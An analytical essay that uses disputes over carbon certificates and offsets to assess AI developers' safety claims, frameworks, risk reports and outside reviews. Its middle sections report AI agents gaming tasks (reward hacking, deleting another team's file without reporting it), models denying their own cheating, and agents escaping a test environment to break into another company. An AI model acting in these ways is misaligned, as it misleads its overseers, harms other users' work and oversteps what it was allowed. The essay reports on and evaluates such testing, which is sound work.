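# What carbon offset and certificate accounting disputes teach about AI safety claims

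## How carbon claims and AI safety claims are made

Carbon accounting measures how much greenhouse gas a company, product or country emits, usually to compare the total with a target. For about two decades, companies have met part of their targets by buying energy certificates and offset credits. An energy certificate is a tradable record that a stated source, such as a wind farm, generated one megawatt-hour of electricity. A company can buy the certificate without buying the electricity. An offset credit is a tradable unit representing one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere avoided or removed. Economists, regulators, journalists and buyers have argued ever since about what a company may truthfully say after buying them.

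AI developers now make public claims under similar conditions. A developer announces that the risk from a new model is acceptable, and nearly everyone who has to act on the announcement has no way to test it. The carbon disputes have gone on long enough to provide evidence about which claims fail and which fixes work. People who judge AI safety claims or design checks on them need to know how much of that evidence applies to AI and where the comparison fails.

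### A company becomes "carbon neutral"

Suppose a software company emits 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year by burning gas and petrol, and another 8,000 tonnes from staff flights. It also uses 50,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from the grid. Its accountants follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used private standard, which separates emissions into those from a company's own fuel, its purchased electricity, and the rest of its supply chain, including flights. If the local grid emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour on average, the electricity adds 20,000 tonnes, for a total of 30,000.

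The company then buys 50,000 energy certificates. Under the protocol, it reports two figures for its electricity emissions, one based on grid averages (the location-based method) and one based on the contracts and certificates it has bought (the market-based method). The market-based figure is zero instead of 20,000 tonnes. The company buys 10,000 offset credits for the remaining 10,000 tonnes, which come from fuel and flights.

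Carbon credits come from projects such as planting trees or capturing methane from a landfill, both examples from the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024). The project developer estimates what would have happened without the project, which is the baseline, and claims the difference. An independent auditor checks the plan before the project starts and the results afterwards, and a crediting programme then issues the credits. *Blockchain and Carbon Markets* (2024), an overview of the standards, traces this arrangement to the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. According to the overview, a credible programme must now have a registry that identifies every credit uniquely, public details of every project, and independent third-party validation and verification. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a private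 body, deals with the quality of the credits, while a separate initiative, VCMI, deals with what buyers may claim.

When our company uses its credits, the registry retires them by marking their serial numbers as spent, so that nobody can sell or count them again. Retirement prevents double sale, but it doesn't show which emissions the buyer set the credits against, or whether the buyer could have cut those emissions instead. *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets* (2024) argues that companies should use offsets only for emissions they cannot yet avoid. Because some buyers ignore that rule, careful buyers also face accusations of greenwashing, and many organisations choose not to offset. The paper suggests attaching data to each retirement, so that outsiders could check how a company used the credit without learning its trade secrets.

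Finally, the company hires an accounting or certification firm to check its emissions figures, commonly at a level called limited assurance, where the auditor states only that it saw nothing to suggest a material error. This auditor looks at fuel bills, meter readings and retirement records, and does not normally go back to the forest. The auditor who examined the forest project has no say over the company's advertising. So when the company prints "carbon neutral" on its packaging, each auditor has checked part of the evidence, but quite possibly nobody has checked the claim itself.

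Every number behind that sentence can be correct even if the company's boilers, cars and flights, and the power stations on its grid, still emit the same 30,000 tonnes as before. Any change happened at the wind farms and project sites, and the long dispute over offsets is mostly about how often nothing changed there either.

### A developer says the risk is low

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a good AI example because it publishes a lot and outsiders have reviewed some of it. The process starts with a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the protections around them.

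The developer then tests the model and publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale with extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic judged that the model met the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which is that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not meet the higher threshold, which is that it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It raised its rating for alignment risk, the danger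 that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Those ratings are words on a scale. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) recorded in the change log of the previous model's system card that it had corrected the alignment rating in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Such a slip can happen in any long document, and Anthropic disclosed it. But a carbon auditor who doubted the 20,000 tonnes above could check the figure by multiplying the meter reading by the grid factor, and there is no comparable calculation for checking a rating of "low".

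The word rests on an argument. In the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, that argument consists of eight numbered claims. Among other things, the company contends that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice, that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in several of the remaining cases, and that it has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. A critic can challenge any of these premises. The report also lists changes Anthropic had made to its own policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company therefore sets the thresholds it is assessed against, and can change them. That may well be reasonable while the science is young, but a reader has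 to check which version of the threshold a rating refers to.

Some AI developers let outsiders review their safety claims. Anthropic's main outside reviewer in 2026 has been METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the terms of its work have varied a good deal within one autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

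Anthropic later gave evaluators deeper access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety but can let evaluators see it and report their conclusions. The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters even when everybody accepts the current risk, because a framework ties a developer's promises to thresholds.

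The deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explained that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid speeding up competitors. They added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public therefore has a thin review without redactions and a better-informed one whose evidence is mostly hidden. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more disclosure than the average carbon assurance letter provides.

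Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the September system card for 5.1, and a new system card came with it. Unlike a carbon inventory, which describes a year that is over, an AI safety claim describes a product that its maker may replace before the reviewers have finished.

Much of both processes is voluntary. Few companies have to buy certificates or offsets, although the European Union requires many large companies to report their emissions. California's SB 53 now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and the EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks. Deep access for outside evaluators such as METR still depends mainly on company pledges.

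### Paper compliance and purchasable compliance

Two kinds of hollow claim turn up in both fields, and they need different remedies.

Paper compliance means meeting a requirement in documents without changing the conduct or system it concerns. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the example of a firm that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits to support it. Someone who compares the pledge with what the firm does will find the gap, if the firm gives them access.

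Purchasable compliance means meeting a requirement by paying for a certificate, credit or service without changing one's own system. The imaginary software company did this when it bought 10,000 credits and left its boilers and flights unchanged. Its documents may still be accurate, since the company paid, the registry retired the units, and a landfill somewhere may have stopped leaking methane. An inspector who compares the documents with the company's conduct finds nothing wrong, because the company never promised to act differently. The inspector has to ask instead whether the purchased benefit exists and whether a purchase should count at all.

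Defenders of credits have a fair answer to the second. Offset Guide's *Common Criticisms of Carbon Offsets* explains that credits let companies fund cheap emission cuts they could not otherwise reach, and that a tonne cut has the same effect on the atmosphere wherever it happens. The guide also warns that a company that can meet its whole target with credits may keep investing in high-emission equipment and lock in those emissions for decades. Project developers may resist regulation, because a cut that the law requires is no longer additional (it would have happened anyway) and so earns no credits. The guide reports that many observers therefore want credits to supplement a company's own cuts, not replace them.

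The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* includes an offsetting policy among its environmental requirements, particularly for high-risk applications, and names carbon credits as one way to carry it out. Under this proposal, a developer could meet an environmental requirement by buying credits. It is much less clear whether a developer could meet a safety requirement this way, since no market sells credits for avoided AI risk.

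### Where the comparison came from

People were comparing AI marketing with greenwashing well before system cards drew much concern. In July 2017 the research firm Gartner (2017) complained that more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI companies or said they used AI, and accused many of "AI washing", by analogy with firms that exaggerate how green they are. The term meant overstating how much AI a product contains, and academics mostly still use it that way. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, attributes AI washing to pressure from capital markets, and greenwashing to pressure for environmental legitimacy. It cites earlier work which found that symbolic talk about AI helped firms get bank loans. Elsayed's typology is broader and also includes empty ethics pledges.

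A different accusation is safetywashing, which means presenting work or products as making AI safer when they do little or nothing for safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a July post on the forum LessWrong. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron spends little to maintain and a lot to advertise, though Scholl warns in a footnote that the spending figures come from a book hostile to the company. Scholl's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The word was probably not new, since one reader of the post remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

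Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, made a similar case the following January and listed tactics, such as building a safety team, showing it to journalists and giving it little power. Vaintrob suggested outside validation modeled on Certified Humane, an animal-welfare label, but warned that companies might game it. A commenter who had written a report on the Fair Trade movement said that the involvement of major companies seemed to have weakened existing standards and multiplied feeble competing labels. The commenter considered this only weak evidence for limiting AI companies' say over safety decisions, and thought it would be a mistake to shut them out.

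Researchers soon took up the term. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks labelled as safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggested that insurers who price AI risk could make safety-washing less attractive.

The best objection to this comparison also appeared under Vaintrob's post, *Beware safety-washing*. Another reader argued that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the accusation of safety-washing could be used against anyone with a different opinion of it. Vaintrob agreed that this was a danger but doubted that the right approach to climate was as settled as the reader implied. Both have a point. The imaginary company can measure its fuel use, but the tonnes behind its offset credits are an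 estimate of what would have happened to a landfill or forest without the offset project. An AI developer's "low" rating resembles that estimate far more than the fuel measurement, so the carbon evidence most relevant to AI comes from cases where accountants had to estimate.

The order in which to check a claim follows from this. An excellent audit cannot rescue a claim that counts the wrong thing, so the questions about content come before the questions about people:

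1. What does the claim count: contracts and documents, or conditions in the system itself?
2. Does the evidence fit the system in use, down to the hour and place for electricity and the model version for AI?
3. What is the claimed benefit compared with?
4. Will the benefit last, and has the harm merely moved somewhere else?
5. Could the company have bought its compliance?
6. Who chose the auditor, and who paid?
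7. Who punishes a false claim, and how do companies respond to the threat?

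## What a claim counts: contracts or conditions on site

The software company in the earlier example reported 20,000 tonnes based on the grid it used and zero based on the certificates it bought. Both figures can be true, and most problems arise when a reader mistakes one for the other.

AI developers also publish both kinds of statement, some about what they have written or paid for and some about how a model behaves. The difference is easiest to see in electricity, where simple arithmetic shows exactly what is left out.

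### Two figures for the same electricity

The location-based method multiplies the megawatt-hours a company used in each region by the average emission rate of all the power plants there, regardless of who has bought which plant's output, according to Green-e (2025), a programme that certifies renewable electricity. A company can lower the result by using less power or moving to a cleaner grid, but otherwise it mostly has to wait for the grid to change.

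The market-based method starts from the same megawatt-hours but assigns emission rates based on what the company has bought. If the company holds a certificate or supply contract for a megawatt-hour, it uses the emission rate of the generator named there, which is zero for a wind farm. The certificate or contract must first meet minimum conditions, which the protocol calls Quality Criteria. For any other electricity, the company should use the rate of the residual mix, which is the grid's power excluding all claimed clean power.

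According to a flow chart in GHG Protocol (2023), a company must use both methods and report two totals if any of its sites is in a market where customers can get supplier-specific data through contracts. Otherwise, it reports only the location-based total.

This rule dates from the protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance ("scope 2" is its name for emissions from purchased electricity, heat and steam). A market-based figure of zero doesn't show that a company's servers run on a coal-heavy grid. The location-based figure reflects that grid but leaves out the company's contract with a wind farm. With both figures, an investor can compare what the company buys with the grids it depends on.

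The protocol governs a company's inventory but not its advertising, which can still lead with the lower number. According to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, the European reporting standards require both figures, while the international IFRS standards require only the location-based one. Voluntary target-setting programmes add their own rules.

### How 40,000 tonnes disappear

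A hypothetical grid supplies 1,000,000 megawatt-hours a year, half from clean plants with no emissions and half from fossil plants that emit 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The grid emits 400,000 tonnes a year, an average of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

One firm uses 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, and its location-based emissions figure is 40,000 tonnes. It then buys 100,000 certificates from existing clean plants, and its market-based figure drops to zero.

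The firm has claimed 100,000 of the clean megawatt-hours, so the other customers share the remaining 900,000, of which 400,000 are clean and 500,000 are fossil. The fossil plants still emit 400,000 tonnes, so the residual mix is 0.444 tonnes per megawatt-hour (400,000 divided by 900,000). If the other customers use that rate, they report all 400,000 tonnes. If they use the ordinary average of 0.4, they report 360,000 tonnes, and nobody reports the other 40,000.

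| Rates in use | The firm | All other customers | Sum of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid average for everyone | 40,000 t | 360,000 t | 400,000 t |
| Certificates for the firm, residual mix (0.444) for the rest | 0 t | 400,000 t | 400,000 t |
| Certificates for the firm, grid average (0.4) for the rest | 0 t | 360,000 t | 360,000 t |
| Certificates for the firm, fossil-only rate (0.8) for the rest | 0 t | 720,000 t | 720,000 t |

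The power stations emit 400,000 tonnes in every row.

In the third row, the firm and its neighbours have both counted the same clean power, the firm through its certificates and the neighbours through an average that still includes it. This is double counting, though nobody in the example has lied or broken a rule. GHG Protocol acknowledges that it happens wherever residual mix data are missing or companies don't apply them, and that it systematically overstates clean supply. Each grid needs its own up-to-date residual mix, and in many places nobody calculates one.

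The protocol's proposed revision would remove the grid average as a fallback, so customers without a residual mix would have to use a fossil-only rate for any power they could not match to a clean source. They could still claim their share of clean plants that the public or all customers already fund. In the protocol's example, a company whose standard supply is 20 percent clean could claim that 20 percent and would have to buy certificates for the other 80 percent to report zero emissions. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the other customers have no such share to claim. The fossil-only rate then overstates emissions by 320,000 tonnes, a far bigger error than the grid average produces. But this error raises the emissions that customers report, which gives them a reason to demand a proper residual mix.

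The second row matters as much as the third, because its accounting is correct and yet total emissions have not changed. The firm's 40,000 tonnes are now attributed to its neighbours, whose emission rate has risen by 11 percent even though they did nothing differently. Fixing double counting makes the market-based figures add up, but it doesn't establish whether the purchase reduced emissions.

### What certificates did for corporate targets

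Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Nature Climate Change, 2022). They tracked the disclosed electricity emissions of 115 companies from 2015 to 2019. An outside body had approved these companies' climate targets as consistent with the Paris Agreement. They then recalculated the trend without the reductions that the companies had claimed through certificates.

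The companies reported cutting these emissions by about 31 percent, but without the certificates the cut was about 10 percent. The reported path was in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The corrected path missed that goal and was barely in line with the weaker goal of staying well below 2°C. The study estimated that if the companies kept buying certificates at the same rate, 42 percent of the reductions they had committed to would not actually happen.

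That 42 percent depends on the study's assumption that certificates have no effect on emissions, which was based on earlier research finding that corporate purchases were unlikely to lead to extra renewable generation. If certificates have a small effect, the estimate should be a little lower. Only quite a large effect would justify the reported 31 percent.

The two figures can differ greatly at technology companies, and at Microsoft one was roughly twenty times the other. For the financial year that ended in June 2023, the data accompanying its 2024 sustainability report put emissions from purchased electricity at about 8.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and about 0.4 million by the market-based method.

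That gap of 7.7 million tonnes measures how far the lower figure depends on contracts. Some of the reductions may be real, since Microsoft has signed many long-term contracts with wind and solar developers, and some of those plants may exist because of them. A reader has to look at the contracts to find out what they achieved.

### The case for counting contracts

Defenders of the market-based method point out that electricity from every plant on a grid mixes, so nobody can trace an electron from a wind farm to an office. Any rule for assigning emissions to a customer is therefore a convention, including the grid average. The location-based figure applies that average to the megawatt-hours on the company's meter, so only the electricity use is measured on site, even though the figure looks more physical.

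They also appeal to fairness. When the 2015 guidance came out, John Cockin of the British supplier EDF Energy told GreenBiz that many businesses want to be judged on "the decisions they've made" and not just on where they are. EDF sells electricity contracts, so it had an interest in customers getting credit for them, but the point still stands. A factory in a coal region can't do much about its neighbours' power stations, and if an accounting method ignores the factory's contracts, the factory has little reason to sign any.

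The best argument, to my mind the only one that could justify a zero, concerns new plants.

Wind developers usually have to borrow, and lenders want to see that someone has agreed to buy the output for years ahead. Suppose our firm signs such a contract, a new wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours, and fossil plants produce that much less. The firm has then cut the grid's emissions by 80,000 tonnes, to 320,000. That reduction is twice the firm's original reported emissions, but its location-based figure falls by only 8,000 tonnes, from 40,000 to 32,000, because every customer shares the improvement. The location-based method therefore misses nine tenths of the reduction the firm caused.

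The firm's market-based figure is zero for both purchases, although this one cut emissions by 80,000 tonnes and the one from existing plants cut none. The figure therefore understates the firm's contribution here, whereas it overstated it for the existing plants.

The evidence therefore supports claims based on a long-term contract that a new plant needed to get built, on a grid where its output displaces fossil power. It gives very little support to claims based on spare certificates from plants that were already running. According to GHG Protocol, the purchases that draw the most criticism are certificates sold separately from the power, certificates from existing plants, and certificates from plants that can't deliver to the buyer's grid. Its revision would tighten the rules on delivery and require most large companies to match their purchases to the hours when they use the power.

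Those rules would also exclude some useful contracts from the market-based figure, since a company in one region can finance a wind farm in another. GHG Protocol accepts that corporate investment in such projects is a key driver of new clean energy. It wants companies to estimate what the purchase changed across the whole power system and to report that estimate separately from their inventory, because the two "address different questions", as its *Public Consultation Scope 2* explains. Companies would then have one figure based on where they use power, one based on what they bought and one estimating what their purchases changed.

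The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, but the argument continues, and the organisation expects to publish the final standard in late 2027. *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* (Worland, 2026) describes executives who become guarded or go quiet when the subject comes up in interviews.

### Documents, spending and behaviour in AI

Many statements about AI safety resemble the market-based figure. A developer may say that it has a safety framework, that it paid an outside firm for an audit, or that it has promised a share of its computing power to safety research. These statements describe documents, payments or promises, and they could all stay true even if the model became less safe.

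Other statements concern the model's behavior, such as how often it helps with a dangerous request or cheats on a task. These need a test, and the results can embarrass the company that asked for it.

A safety argument often contains both kinds of claim. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, includes a claim about the models' hidden capabilities and a claim about the company's own work, that it considered enough ways for things to go wrong. An auditor would need quite different evidence for each.

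Document claims do have advantages. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a framework exists, and critics can hold a developer to a published commitment. A framework may also lead a developer to delay a dangerous model or never release it. Public tests of released models won't register that benefit, just as the location-based method barely registers the contract behind the new wind farm. Developers can fairly ask for credit for such decisions, but they should then describe them, because the existence of a framework doesn't show that it changed any decision.

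### One company, two models, 8.0 and 62.8 percent

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, at the start of December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published it for 20 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

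*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the scenarios as running in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an AI agent's task was to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate on the list. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent.

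Google DeepMind had a published safety framework when it released each of its three models. One of them cheated in 62.8% of its runs and another in 8.0%, but a customer who knew only about the framework could not have predicted which one cheated more. For someone choosing a model to run unsupervised, that difference matters far more than the shared framework.

The result doesn't show that Google broke its framework. Such frameworks mostly deal with severe harms, like help with weapons or large cyberattacks, and a deleted file falls far below their thresholds. The result doesn't show that the framework had no effect either, because nobody has tested a version of either model that Google built without one. The models also differ in age, size and training.

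Cheating on small tasks may still bear on the larger risks. Gray Swan files the benchmark under loss of control, and the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the connection directly. Some evidence for it appears in a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The report also describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to ask a developer hard questions about its framework, but it can't be used to answer them.

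### How solid a measured rate is

A cheating rate is a less direct measurement than a meter reading because it averages over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 percent could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios or that it has a small chance of cheating in all of them, and a business would want to know which. The difference between 0.8 percent and the 1.1 percent scored by OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol hardly matters, but the gap between 8.0 and 62.8 percent is far too wide for one or two odd scenarios to explain.

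Instructions can greatly change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records individually. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent when the instructions changed from giving no warning to listing forbidden acts and threatening automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more when warned. A developer who reported only the 8.5 percent figure would be giving an accurate rate, but only for the strictest instructions.

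In the same study, without a warning, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly, a gap that would go unnoticed if nobody checked. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 percent of one set of logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs in another, so the apparent amount of cheating depended heavily on who looked and how.

Rankings can also change with the test. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks. According to a Chinese-language report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8 and 9.1 percent. On Gray Swan's list, OpenAI's best model is ahead of Anthropic's, whose Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1 percent. The July results cover older models and different tasks, so the two results don't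 contradict each other. But neither shows that one company's models are more honest in general.

Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for a test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit to cheating when the institute asked them. Human reviewers and AI judges can also miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) partly addresses this by planting a known shortcut in each task so that software can automatically detect when a model takes it. This is closer to a meter, though it counts only the use of planted shortcuts.

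Gray Swan also has business ties to the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* advertises that Anthropic and OpenAI use its platform, and those two companies hold the top seven places in the cheating test. These ties aren't evidence that the result is biased, and the tracker has a published independence policy. But the test items are kept private so that they don't end up in training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking the benchmark.

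### Putting both kinds of claim side by side

The 2015 guidance suggests a simple format for AI. Wherever a developer reports a commitment or a payment, it should print a measured result for the model alongside, and neither should replace the other. For example, "We have a safety framework" would appear next to "this model cheated in 62.8 percent of runs on an outside test". Readers would see that having a framework doesn't settle how the model behaves, and the developer could explain why the framework matters anyway.

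Electricity accounting also shows how a company can get around such a format. A company that can choose which emissions figure to advertise will tend to choose the lower one, so a rule for AI has to cover the headline and the summary as well as the appendix. The two entries must also cover the same products. Putting a company-wide framework beside a test result for the company's best model would mislead people about its other products.

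The residual mix gives a way to correct for that. The three Google models above have an average cheating rate of 29.8 percent. If Google advertised only Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0 percent, the average for the other two would be 40.7 percent, and a customer who used 29.8 for them would make the same mistake as the neighbours who went on using 0.4. These averages are only illustrative because they weight each model equally, regardless of how many people use it. Once a developer has singled out its best result, nobody should apply the company's average to its other models.

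AI buyers could use a counterpart to the fossil-only fallback too. When a developer publishes no result for a model, a buyer could assume the worst comparable model's rate until a test shows otherwise. This would sometimes be unfair to the developer of a good model, as the 720,000 tonnes were unfair to the other customers. But the developer can correct the error by allowing a test, while the buyer usually has no way to correct it.

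An outsider can add up every electricity customer's report, compare the sum with the 400,000 tonnes from the power stations, and discover that 40,000 are missing. Nobody can do the same with AI developers' claims, because nobody knows the total risk from AI models. A risk that no developer has counted will turn up only if somebody tests for it or it causes harm.

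## Matching the evidence to the hour, the place and the model version

An accurate figure can still describe the wrong thing. A certificate may come from a solar farm that was generating nothing when the buyer used the power, and a safety test may describe a model that its developer has since replaced. Carbon accountants have argued since 2022 about how closely a purchase must match the electricity it covers. The companies that would have to follow the new rule have had a large influence on it, and the same could happen with a similar rule for AI.

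### Solar power at night

Under the 2015 guidance, certificates should match consumption "as closely as possible" in time and come from the same market. According to GHG Protocol, in practice this has meant certificates from the same year and from anywhere in a market as large as the European Union, or the United States and Canada together. With this annual matching, a company adds up its electricity use and its certificates for the year and reports zero emissions from electricity if the totals agree.

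Hourly matching makes the same comparison separately for every hour, so a surplus at noon can't cover a shortage at midnight unless a battery stored the power in between.

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 10 megawatts, or 240 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner buys the output of a solar farm that also produces 240 megawatt-hours a day, running at 30 megawatts for eight hours and producing nothing for the other sixteen. For simplicity, assume every day is the same.

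| Megawatt-hours | Eight sunny hours | Sixteen dark hours | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre uses | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| The solar farm produces | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Matched hour by hour | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Under annual matching, all of the power counts as clean, but under hourly matching only 80 of the 240 megawatt-hours do, or 33 percent. At the residual mix of 0.444 tonnes per megawatt-hour from the earlier example, the unmatched 160 megawatt-hours add about 71 tonnes of emissions a day, or 26,000 tonnes a year, which the annual method counts as zero.

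The owner can't raise the score by buying more panels, since even ten times as many would leave it at 33 percent. A wind farm that supplied 5 megawatts through the dark hours would raise it to 67 percent. A battery big enough to carry the midday surplus into the night would raise it to 100 percent, ignoring losses. Supporters of hourly matching like the rule mainly because it rewards companies for buying what a clean grid still lacks.

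Grid operators adjust their power plants every few minutes, but GHG Protocol chose the hour because companies can realistically collect hourly data.

### Power from a grid that can't reach the buyer

Deliverability applies the same test to place. The plant named on the certificate must be on the buyer's grid, or on a grid with enough transmission to send power there. If the solar farm above is in Texas, whose grid has few connections to other states, and the data centre is in Virginia, the matched share drops from 33 percent to zero.

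Companies often trade certificates without regard to such limits. Norway exports at least twice as many certificates as it does physical electricity, according to *Integrating a decade of learning in voluntary low carbon electricity markets*, from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), the main body that approves companies' climate targets. A factory elsewhere in Europe can therefore claim Norwegian hydropower that the grid could not have delivered to it.

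GHG Protocol proposes using fixed regions to approximate where power can actually be delivered. Because this changes with congestion on transmission lines, the regions will sometimes be wrong. Some regions also do not have enough clean power. Respondents to GHG Protocol's consultation reported that the certificates available in Bangladesh fell 65 percent short of consumption.

Even a perfect match in time and place doesn't show that the purchase led anyone to build a new plant, since the owner of an old dam can sell certificates for every hour of the night. *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026) makes this objection and accuses GHG Protocol of relying on studies that tested hourly matching, deliverability and newly built plants together, then adopting only the first two. The chair of the standards board replied on 24 August that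 the working group and the board would consider the point.

### Who answered the consultation

About 45 outside experts spent two years on the proposed revision, and GHG Protocol opened it for comment on 20 October 2025. The main change would require hourly matching and deliverability from large organisations that use certificates, while smaller ones could keep matching annually. In an early analysis, GHG Protocol found that a size threshold could exempt most of the companies that report to CDP, a disclosure platform, and still cover the vast majority of electricity use. Companies without hourly meters could use standard consumption profiles, and a "legacy clause" would protect existing contracts.

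GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) counts nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 percent of them, while non-profits and academics sent 13 percent. Support for hourly matching was low, and the fuller *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks it down by type of respondent:

| Respondents who rated hourly matching | Support | Low or no support |
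|---|---|---|
| Companies (429) | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups (76) | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profits (71) | 49% | 45% |
| Academics (31) | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers (21) | 81% | 19% |
| All respondents (909) | 22% | 70% |

Companies and industry groups together gave more than half of the ratings. Without them, support rises to roughly 36 percent and opposition falls to roughly 56 percent, so hourly matching would still have been rejected, but by a much smaller margin. Supporters have interests at stake too, since the group most in favor sells the software that hourly matching would require. Across all ratings, deliverability did a little better than hourly matching, with 30 percent in support and 59 percent against.

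Most opponents gave practical reasons. Of those who rated hourly matching low, 87 percent feared it would discourage companies from buying clean power voluntarily, 86 percent cited cost and paperwork, and 84 percent wanted the rule to be optional. Seventy-one percent also objected that hourly matching would not make inventories meaningfully more accurate. Some argued that nobody can trace electricity through a grid, but that is not enough to make their case, because a solar farm without a battery still could not have powered an office's lights at midnight.

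Tim Mohin, GHG Protocol's chief executive, gave a more positive account in Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*, saying that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". Since 70 percent gave hourly matching little or no support, he can only be right if many of them want another kind of rigour.

Large companies had influence well before the consultation. The Irish Times' *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024) reported, from documents seen by the Financial Times, that Amazon, Meta and Google had funded and lobbied GHG Protocol and had paid for research that supported their positions. The standard-setter therefore took funding from companies whose reported emissions depend on its decisions, although the three didn't all want the same rule and so couldn't all have got what they wanted.

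The World Resources Institute, which co-hosts GHG Protocol, addressed the issue on 21 October 2026, when more than 40 organisations and experts backed a set of principles for governing corporate standards. WRI (2026) agreed that no single industry should have disproportionate influence, but also argued that a voluntary standard has little effect if nobody uses it. Companies can indeed decline to follow a rule they dislike, but this gives those with the most to lose from a strict rule something close to a veto.

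### Two theories of what a purchase does

The standards board considered the responses on 14 July 2026. The minutes, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), describe two rival theories of how corporate purchases reduce emissions.

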